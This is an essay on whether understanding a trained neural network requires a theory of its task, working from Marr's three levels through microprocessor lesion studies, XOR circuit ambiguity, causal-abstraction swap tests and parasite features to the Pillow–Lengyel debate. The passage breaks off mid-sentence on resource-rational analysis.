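# Does understanding a neural network require a theory of its task?

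## What Marr meant by explaining a system from its task

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, adjusting millions or billions of them little by little until the outputs are good. The people who built a network can therefore inspect every number in it and still not know how it works.

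A bottom-up approach to understanding a neural network begins with its parts and works towards a description of what they do together. A top-down approach begins with a theory of the problem the network has to solve, then looks inside the network for what the theory predicts. The best-known argument for the top-down approach is older than today's networks and concerned the brain. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it in *Vision* (1982), a book published after his death. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Someone who knows aerodynamics can make sense of feathers and wings, but nobody could work out aerodynamics just by studying feathers.

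Marr also used the example of certain cells in the retina that respond to light in a small round patch. Light at the centre of the patch has the opposite effect to light at its rim. The wiring of the retina explains how the cells come to behave this way, but explaining why the patch is round, and why its centre and rim have the proportions they have, requires some mathematics about detecting changes of brightness in an image.

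### Three levels and a cash register

Marr held that fully understanding any machine that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the procedure that turns input into output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. By this standard, nobody fully understands a neural network without a theory of its task, however well they know its parts.

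His worked example is a supermarket cash register. What it computes is addition. Why addition, though, and not multiplication? Marr's answer starts from what shoppers and shopkeepers would accept as a fair bill:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
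4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication fails the first rule, since a price multiplied by zero is zero. Addition satisfies all four, and Marr wrote that, as a matter of mathematics, the rules define addition. That is slightly too strong, because addition on a twelve-hour clock satisfies them as well. Order and grouping make no difference there, zero has no effect, and every number has a partner that cancels it. A shop that billed this way would charge $3 for a $7 item and an $8 item together. A fifth rule, that replacing an item with a more expensive one must always raise the bill, excludes clock addition, at least for prices in whole cents. Adding a given item to the basket must then change every possible total by the same amount, which is ordinary addition. This repair leaves Marr's argument intact, but it shows that a list of reasonable-looking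 constraints may not pick out exactly one function, so uniqueness has to be proved.

Nothing so far depends on how the register works. At the algorithmic level, a designer must choose a way to write numbers and a procedure that suits it. The usual procedure for Arabic numerals starts from the rightmost digits and carries, while Roman numerals need a different, clumsier one. At the implementation level, the register has wires and transistors, but a child who adds from right to left on paper may run the same algorithm on very different hardware. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that played unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

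The scheme took a few years to settle. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) described four levels, with an extra one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) illustrated the distinction between levels with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The mathematics of the transform stays the same, but an engineer with fast digital memory will compute it with one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use another.

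Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so some facts need explaining at just one or two of them. Hardware alone explains the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip back and forth. The brain presumably has a circuit with two stable states behind this flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that two solid shapes fit the drawing equally well.

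### The half that an input-output description lacks

Many later readers took the computational level to be a statement of a system's inputs and outputs, such as light intensities and edges. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has argued that this leaves out half of the level, the "why". In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), he says the "why" explains why the function a system computes is appropriate for its task. A table listing the total for every pair of prices would describe the cash register's behaviour perfectly, but a reader of the table still wouldn't know why a shop should want such a machine.

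In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel develop the point against several rival readings, including that of the philosopher Frances Egan, who holds that the computational level specifies only a mathematical function. Shagrir and Bechtel accept this as an account of the "what". On their reading, the "why" consists of facts about the system's surroundings, which we cannot discover by inspecting the system itself.

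In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) give an example from outside vision that is simpler than any of Marr's. A group of cells in the brainstem receives signals that code how fast the eye is moving and sends out signals that code where the eye should point. The cells integrate, in the mathematical sense of adding up velocity over time. They do this rather than, say, factorise numbers because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so the operation in the brain mirrors a relation in the eye it controls. This relation also helped theorists discover what the cells do. Recordings had shown velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and theorists who knew the physics quickly inferred that the cells must integrate.

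Mirroring is Bechtel and Shagrir's own reconstruction, and they acknowledge that Marr never put it that way. They also think he was too optimistic in assuming that theorists can always see the relevant facts about the environment. Theorists could see them in the case of eye movements because the physics of a rotating eye is well understood.

### Two algorithms for one task

Marr and Poggio spent the most effort on stereo vision, the perception of depth from two eyes. Each eye sees the scene from a slightly different place, so an object's image falls in a slightly different position in each. The difference, or disparity, depends on how far away the object is. The hard part of measuring it is working out which spot in the left image belongs with which spot in the right. The psychologist Béla Julesz had shown how hard this is with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like noise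 to either eye alone but fuse into shapes at different depths. Four dots in each image allow sixteen possible pairings, of which four are right and twelve are "false targets".

The two images alone don't determine which items match, so Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, used two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so an item in one image can match at most one item in the other. This is the *uniqueness* rule. Matter comes in cohesive objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, so disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, with jumps only at the edges of objects. This is the *continuity* rule.

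These rules follow from the physics, but that does not show that they are enough to find the right matches. Marr regarded the proof of sufficiency as the central part of a computational theory, and sketched one for the special case of a white surface with black dots. If black dots fill a fraction *v* of the positions in each image, then aligning the images at the correct disparity matches every dot with its counterpart, so black falls on black at a fraction *v* of positions. At a wrong disparity, dots coincide only by chance, at a fraction *v*² of positions. When *v* is 10 per cent, black therefore falls on black at 10 per cent of positions at the correct disparity and 1 per cent at a wrong one. So long as depth changes slowly enough for a patch of surface to contain a fair number of dots, the correct alignment stands out, and the rules lead to it. The demonstration required a dot density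 of about 2 per cent or more, and Marr admitted that he had passed over some subtleties.

This example also shows what the "why" adds. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects in which depth jumps almost everywhere. A brain in that world could contain the same circuit and, wherever a smooth pairing existed, compute the same function. But the function would no longer deliver correct matches, because its success depends on surfaces being mostly smooth, and nothing in the circuit shows that they are.

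Marr and Poggio's first algorithm, from the 1976 article, puts the rules straight into a network. (It is a hand-designed network: nobody trained it.) There is one cell for every possible match, and a cell is on (1) or off (0). Cells on the same line of sight from either eye inhibit one another, which enforces uniqueness. Neighbouring cells at the same disparity excite one another, which favours continuity. All possible matches start switched on, false targets included, and each cell then updates again and again:

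new state = σ(*E* − ε*I* + *C*₀)

Here *E* is the number of active cells in the exciting neighbourhood and *I* the number in the inhibiting one. *C*₀ is the cell's starting state, ε sets the strength of inhibition, and σ gives 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. In one of Marr's examples, where dots filled half of all positions, the hidden shape had emerged after fourteen rounds.

The theory of the task also let Marr find faults in other people's algorithms. An algorithm that Dev published in 1975 placed the inhibition along a line running straight out from the viewer, which assumes that there is only one surface in any direction. Marr could see that this was wrong without running the program, because someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the water's surface and the bottom. The correct assumption is the weaker one that each visible mark lies on only one surface.

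Marr and Poggio treated whether the brain used their algorithm as a separate question, which they left open in 1976. By 1979 they had decided that it did not. *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) listed results that algorithms of this kind could not explain. Some people can still fuse a stereogram when one image is 15 per cent larger than the other. Severely blurring one image does little harm. Eye movements seem to be important, although the algorithm works without them. Without eye movements, people can fuse images only over a range of disparities of roughly 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), which is surprisingly narrow for a system with elaborate machinery against false targets.

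One good piece of evidence had supported the other side. Once two images have fused, an experimenter can pull them apart by up to two degrees before the fusion breaks, and networks of mutually exciting cells show the same kind of persistence. Marr came to think that he and others had read too much into this. Matching works only below about 20 minutes of arc, so persistence up to two degrees more probably belongs to a memory that holds the result of matching. He also objected that real neurons, at about 50 milliseconds a round, would need at least 200 milliseconds for even the easiest stereogram, though he did not consider this objection decisive.

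The replacement algorithm works from coarse to fine. It blurs each image by several different amounts and marks the places where brightness changes sharply. In a heavily blurred image these marks are far apart, so a search over a fairly wide range of disparities finds few false targets. The rough result then guides eye movements that bring the finer images into matching range, and a memory stores the depths as they are found. For the filters that Marr and Poggio assumed, the chance of finding a second, confusable mark is about 5 per cent within one filter width and about 50 per cent within two. The theory therefore predicts, as the older algorithm did not, how filter widths, which experimenters measure with one eye, relate to the range of fusion, which they measure with two.

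The 1976 and 1979 articles begin from the same two facts about surfaces and the same two rules. As Marr put it, only the algorithms had changed. Experiments on human subjects overturned an account of the procedure without changing the account of the problem, which is good evidence that the levels can be separated in practice. This is weaker evidence that the account of the problem was right, because experiments used to choose between two algorithms for the same task do not test the description of the task.

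Grimson, who had written the computer version of the coarse-to-fine algorithm, reported in *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm* (1984) that the algorithm needed changes. Criticism of the task description came much later. In *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, Goncalves and Welchman (2017) argue that a system does not make the best use of two images if it looks only for correct matches. Features that fail to match also provide evidence against unlikely depths, and a neural network that they optimised to extract depth from natural images used both kinds. Surfaces are as smooth as Marr supposed, but he may have mistaken matching for the problem itself, when it is only one way to estimate depth.

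### What a trained network consists of

Unlike Marr and Poggio's network, Goncalves and Welchman's got its connections from training. Such a network consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers the units produce, called *activations*, change with each input. A layer of a thousand units produces a list of a thousand activations, which one can treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. In Marr's terms, the weights and units belong to the implementation level.

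Training requires a measure of success, the *training objective*. The procedure works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make the measure better or worse, and nudges the weight accordingly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their initial training from next-word prediction: given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly the units of text are "tokens", which are often pieces of words.)

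Researchers who work from the inside look for *circuits*, groups of internal parts that together produce some behaviour, and explain the behaviour by naming those parts and describing how they interact. They often use *linear probes* and *ablation*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to recover some quantity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it. To test whether the network uses a part, researchers ablate it, which means disabling it and seeing what changes. Some researchers also use "top-down" for methods that read and steer whole patterns of activation. In that sense, the term marks a contrast with studying single units and doesn't refer to starting from a theory of the task.

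### Three things "the task" can mean

A cash register has an obvious task, but a trained network's "task" can mean at least three things, and an explanation based on one meaning may fail for another.

A system's task can mean its training objective. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply Marr's levels to a program that learned to play Atari video games. Critics had complained that the program did not really know what a paddle or a ball was. Hamrick and Mohamed reply that its goal was to maximise the score, not to discover objects. Anyone who wants a system that understands objects could start by giving it a different objective.

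It can also mean the *ideal solution*, the best possible output for each input given the objective and the *data-generating process*, that is, the rules, often partly random, that produce the training data. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" the rest. In next-word prediction the usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model had given to the word that actually came. A model that gives "tea" a probability *p* and "coffee" the remainder pays on average

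−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. (With natural logarithms the average penalty there is 0.61; at *p* = 0.9 it is 0.76.) So the ideal solution is to report the true odds. The objective alone does not contain the figure of 70 per cent, any more than two retinal images contain the smoothness of surfaces. It comes from the process that generated the text.

This is the closest of the three meanings to Marr's computational level, because it gives a reason why one output is right and another wrong. But Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr wanted to identify the function that a system actually computes, if only in idealised form. Theorists who model the mind as an ideal reasoner, by contrast, describe the function that it should compute and assume that the real system comes close. For a trained network, that assumption needs checking case by case. A *task-level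 explanation*, which accounts for a network's behaviour or structure from the problem it was trained on, is only as good as the match between the ideal solution and what the network does. Critics of Marr also doubt that researchers can identify the right problem in advance.

Finally, "the task" can mean the job that people use the model for. Hamrick and Mohamed also discuss a hospital tool that predicts when patients are about to deteriorate, and they say its goal is better outcomes for patients. But a tool of this kind learns from records, and it can predict those records very well without helping patients, for instance if its warnings come too late to act on or so often that staff ignore them. Hamrick and Mohamed put this goal at the computational level, along with the game player's score, although training pushed the game player towards its score, while better outcomes are what the hospital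 hopes for.

Language models add a complication because their objective changes partway through training. Developers follow next-word prediction with further training, which accounts for a growing share of the improvement in what models can do, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on the international report of that name. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted towards answers that score well. This changes the ideal solution even when the facts stay the same. If a right guess earns one point and a wrong guess none, the best policy after the phrase in the example is to answer "tea" every time, and a model that still said "coffee" three times in ten would lose points. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, which puts the best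 policy somewhere between the earlier model's and always answering "tea".

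## A microprocessor and small logic networks studied without their task

Marr's claim that a machine's parts are not enough to explain it is hard to test on a brain, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare the results with. Engineers have one for a computer chip, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used (with close variants) in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari home console. They wanted to see whether the methods would lead to anything like what an electrical engineering student learns.

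Jonas and Kording worked on a simulation of the microprocessor. A team called Visual6502 had stripped the casing from real chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches, connect. The simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording chose three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so each behaviour was ten seconds of the game starting up.

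One experiment copied the study of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

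A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs, out of the three games tested, is not necessarily specialised for Donkey Kong. The game is a list of instructions stored outside the chip, and the chip carries out whatever list it receives. The transistor belongs to a general-purpose part, such as an adder. If Donkey Kong's start-up uses that part in a way that the other two games don't, damage to it will stop only Donkey Kong of the three, but might also stop a fourth game. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would follow the same reasoning as a neuroscientist who might well call a patch of brain a face area because people needed it only for recognising faces. A transistor whose loss had no effect may still be useful, since starting three games exercises only some of what the chip can do.

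The other methods also produced patterns that resemble published findings about brains:

- Sorting the transistors by their wiring gave several "cell types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual system prefer particular stimuli. The five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness.
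- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- Compressing all the activity into six components did best. Some components closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

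An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from the registers, adds them and stores the result, and the cycle starts again. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Finding the clock and the read-write signal is a success, but none of the analyses came close to this description.

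### What the chip experiment leaves open

Jonas and Kording thought that better theories were the most obvious thing that would have helped. If they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. This agrees with Marr, but a theory of the wrong task may be no better than none. Jonas and Kording started by describing the chip as running three games, which led them towards transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong. The useful description was that the chip executes instructions, some of which are additions.

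Critics doubted that the chip was a fair stand-in for a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski pointed out that a processor keeps its software separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". A trained neural network is more like the brain in this respect, because its weights hold what it has learned. A part that the network needs for only one behaviour could therefore really be specialised for that behaviour.

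The experiment was also crude. Jonas and Kording held each transistor on for a whole run and recorded only whether a picture appeared. They never copied a transistor's state from one run into another, or changed one number in a program and traced the effects. They thought ablation would have been far more meaningful if they had also controlled the exact code the chip was running. So the failure of these methods does not show that better experiments on the parts would fail.

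Neural networks allow better experiments. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends testing neuroscience's tools on them because researchers can observe and manipulate them perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that only computing resources limit this access. A researcher can set any activation to any value, leave everything else alone, and repeat the run exactly.

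Partly in response to the chip study, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) proposed in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* that a system is understood when someone can name the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a desired way. They prove that no general procedure can find those changes for every system, even with full knowledge of the parts. This is a worst-case result, and they also describe simple systems for which the problem is solvable. Their definition still requires someone to specify the desired behaviour.

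### One logic function, thousands of explanations

When a network is small enough, researchers can try everything, so crude experiments are no longer an excuse. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether a network's behaviour has a single circuit-level explanation. They trained a network with eighteen connections (two inputs, two layers of three units and one output) to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

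They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five subnetworks still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each one by assigning every unit a logic gate that fitted its activations, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one is). The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

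One unit can be several gates because it outputs a number, and the person interpreting it has to decide which numbers count as 1. Suppose that a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With a cut-off at 0.25 the unit is an OR gate, and with a cut-off at 0.75 it is an AND gate. If the rest of the circuit can be read to match either choice, the activations do not determine which gate the unit is.

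Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its place in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They found 56 such formulas up to three steps deep. They tested two of them with the swapping method explained in the next part of this section. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

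When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of their networks from two units per layer to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one either.

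These counts probably exaggerate the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But the conflict is real, because a unit that computes OR is doing something different from a unit that computes AND. The researchers knew exactly what the network computes, but this was no help in choosing between the 56 formulas, because all of them reproduce XOR's four-line table.

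When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell as they went from one function to four, and did not clearly change after that. They had expected the fall, reasoning that a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity. The extra functions narrowed the choice of explanations by constraining the network itself, not by giving the researchers a reason to prefer one explanation.

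Whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several explanations, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. But finding out which algorithm the network runs requires determining which explanation is correct.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

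The swapping method is part of a theory called causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for research into the inner workings of AI models. According to the theory, a network runs an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effects as changing the corresponding part of the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. For a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, the answer is yes. It becomes no if a square replaces one of the diamonds, because then only the smiling faces match. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers yes when B₁ = B₂. Testing whether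 a network uses this algorithm takes four steps.

1. Map each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. Say that B₁ corresponds to a certain group of units.
2. Choose two inputs. Let the *base* be two diamonds and two smiling faces, so that B₁ and B₂ are both "same" and the answer is yes. Let the *source* be any input whose first pair differs.
3. Work out what the algorithm would do with the base if B₁ took its value from the source. B₁ becomes "different", B₂ stays "same", and the answer changes to no.
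4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the chosen units with the activations they had on the source. If the mapping is right, the network should now answer no, although it is still looking at two matching pairs.

Researchers repeat this swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*. A successful swap shows that changing the activations changes the network's answer to match the algorithm's, which a successful linear probe does not show.

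In a network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand, the mapping is easy to see. One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative results replaced by zero. Both are zero exactly when the first two inputs match, so together they represent B₁. The mapping is rarely this simple in trained networks. In earlier work on a network trained on this puzzle, Geiger and others could not match the variables to groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the axes of the activation space, so that a variable could correspond to a weighted sum of many units.

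A further round of training, called *distributed alignment search*, finds the rotation by adjusting it until the network passes as many swap tests as possible. The researcher supplies the algorithm, and this training searches for a mapping that makes the algorithm fit the network.

### How much freedom the mapping can have

A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test on every network that solves it. The proof needs some further conditions, which they consider realistic. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and each possible output must be produced by some setting of each layer.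 The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

If no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, the activations at each layer identify the input exactly. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and set activations that make the network give that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

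Experiments went further than the theorem. On the same-or-different puzzle, a flexible mapping reached more than 80 per cent agreement on a network with random, untrained weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Sutter and colleagues also used a language task: after a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop", the model has to complete "Bob gave the bag to" with "Ann". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, and it could also be aligned with trained models too small to have learned the task. Because untrained networks can pass this kind of test, passing it gives very little evidence about what training has produced.

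One way to make the test informative again is to allow only rotations or other linear mappings. In the language task, linear mappings came close to full agreement only once the model had finished training, and their score roughly tracked the model's progress. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which does not follow from a theory of the task. For example, the facts about who gave the bag to whom do not imply that the order of the names must lie along a straight line in the space of activations. The assumption is also sometimes false. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the sequences non-linearly, although in 2025 they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large language model.

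Another limit is to require that the mapping work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. A theory of the task does help here, because it implies that only the order of the names matters. A mapping that fails on unfamiliar names therefore does not capture the variable that the algorithm describes. Choosing the right new inputs also depends on knowing which differences should not matter.

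Even linear mappings can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". They then looked for this rule in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles ordinary agreement well, and found it using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping the subject's gender between sentences changed the verb from singular to plural, as if the model used the rule.

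The model has one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The two are normally unrelated, but the mapping joined them, so that a difference in gender moved the activations along the direction for number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear mappings can produce one whenever two such directions exist and the activations are well enough separated. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match between the effects of interventions, such as swaps, does not by itself locate each variable in the network.

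Knowledge of the task exposes the error in the gender rule, because anyone who knows English can reject it. The other main example in *Parasite Features* is harder to reject. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A published benchmark had proposed that language models might do the same, and Sutter and colleagues searched for the carried one in Llama 3.1 8B. They again found a mapping that passed. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry of zero from 18 + 11 changed the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the schoolbook method predicts.

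But ablating the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 per cent to 98.8. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence that the model was hardly using those dimensions to add, though not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The geometry also looked wrong. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the sentences lay in the regions of activation space that produced the matching verbs. For the carried 1, the direction that separated the sums was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

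A theory of addition would not have revealed this mistake. The benchmark included carrying because it is a sensible way to add, but the rules that make addition the right operation do not require it. Knowledge of the task ruled out a variable that made no sense, but it also made a false one look plausible. Identifying the false one required an ablation and an inspection of the activations.

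## Arguments for and against starting from the task

Starting from the task risks assuming that a network uses a reasonable method when it doesn't. The carrying variable wrongly attributed to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, came from a reasonable idea about how to add. Marr thought the risk worth taking because an algorithm is usually easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that carries it out.

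Research on speech offers some support for starting from the task. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits lie, but better understood what each structure does only after someone had worked out which steps speech processing might require. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the same is true of language models. Researchers have located parts of a GPT model that carry facts, such as the capital of France, but intervening on those parts did not reliably edit the facts. Perhaps a theory of the steps in recalling a fact would have helped researchers identify the parts' correct role, though nobody has shown that it would.

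Marr's approach could also provide one theory for many machines. If the next word is "tea" 70 per cent of the time, the ideal prediction is 70 per cent for every network, whatever its architecture. One theory can also cover systems that use very different procedures. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and a system can approximate it without containing anything that looks like the rule. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) describes a model that stores past examples and activates those that resemble the present case. The stored examples act as prior expectations, and activating them by resemblance serves to weigh the evidence. But because the theory fits both kinds of system, a researcher cannot use it to determine which kind they are studying.

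In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) add an argument that applies to AI systems but not to brains, because people wrote the training objective of a language model, whereas theorists have to infer what problems evolution shaped the brain to solve. They therefore propose to start from the objective, work out what behaviour it should produce, and compare the model with that ideal solution. Any difference between the two then needs an explanation at a lower level of analysis.

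One of their examples uses the rules of probability. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 1, so

P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0.

When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, for the probabilities of related events, its answers systematically broke rules like this one, in a pattern similar to people's. The rules let researchers recognise the errors and measure their size, but do not explain them.

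The ideal solution depends on the data-generating process as well as the objective, so knowing the objective is far from enough to determine it. For a language model, that process includes nearly everything that leads people to write what they write, and many leading developers keep their training data private. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that researchers have failed to predict many of these models' abilities from the objective, data and architecture alone. They also warn against assuming that a simple objective produces simple processing. Natural selection favors animals that survive and reproduce, which is a simple criterion, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

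### Tasks that nobody can state

In 2019 the neuroscientists Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel debated the value of Marr's levels at a symposium in Cambridge, and *The Journal of Physiology* later published both sides. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, accepts that starting from the task works for easy problems. His example is finding the direction of a sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by roughly

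delay = *d* sin θ / *c*,

where *d* is the distance between the ears, θ the angle of the source from straight ahead and *c* the speed of sound. For ears 20 centimetres apart and a source 45 degrees to one side, this comes to about 0.4 milliseconds. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for the brain to measure such delays. Signals from the two ears would travel along nerve fibres that delay them by different amounts, to cells that respond when both signals arrive together. Experimental evidence for circuits of this kind, in owls, came decades later.

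Nobody has a formula like this for recognising a cat. Pillow argues that for hard problems such as object recognition, it is difficult even to describe the task meaningfully. Marr tried to get from images to objects using blobs, which are places where brightness changes sharply, and a "2½-D sketch", which records the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces. Pillow calls these dead ends of computer vision. Systems that learn from large collections of images have overtaken them.

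It is unclear how much this counts against Marr's general argument. Blobs and sketches are representations, and Marr had already replaced his stereo algorithm without giving up his theory of the stereo task. But image classification doesn't come with a similarly useful theory. A modern image classifier has a clear objective, which is to match the labels that people gave to the training pictures, and its ideal solution is to report how likely people are to apply each label to a given picture. That specifies what to compute but gives almost no reason why one picture deserves the label "cat" and another doesn't, so it hardly helps anyone decide what to look for inside the network. Pillow's objection therefore seems right for a large class of tasks, including some that made neural networks famous.

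Lengyel's article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, explains why he still values the levels nearly forty years after Marr's book. *Blueprints of the Mind*, a short introduction to the levels, describes Lengyel's position as pluralist and as an extension of Marr's original insight. Lengyel and Pillow disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Pillow objects to making the levels the default framework and to ranking the computational level above the others, but he doesn't want neuroscientists to forget the levels. He thinks that for difficult problems it often makes sense to look carefully at data before attempting a theory.

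### Architecture and learning rule shape the solution

For digital computers, Pillow accepts that the levels are as loosely coupled as Marr thought. A lecturer can explain the problem of sorting a list and several algorithms that solve it without discussing the chip that runs them. But in a neural network the connections do the computing, and what the network can compute often depends on its architecture and the rule that trains it. Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio later proposed adding learning as a further level, above the computational one.

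Ku and colleagues report a case in which knowing how a system processes its input led to a better prediction than knowing its task would have. If a language model that accepts images handles all the objects in a picture at once, and represents their colours and shapes with shared parts, then objects with features in common should interfere with one another. The models behave this way. They easily find an object that differs from everything around it, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares, they do worse as the number of other objects grows. They also sometimes attach one object's colour to another object's shape. Describing a picture correctly does not require these mistakes, so the task alone gives no reason to expect them.

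One reply is to make the system's limits part of the problem. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, place this kind of analysis between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. Instead of asking for the best answer, a theorist asks for the best procedure *a* once its cost counts against it:

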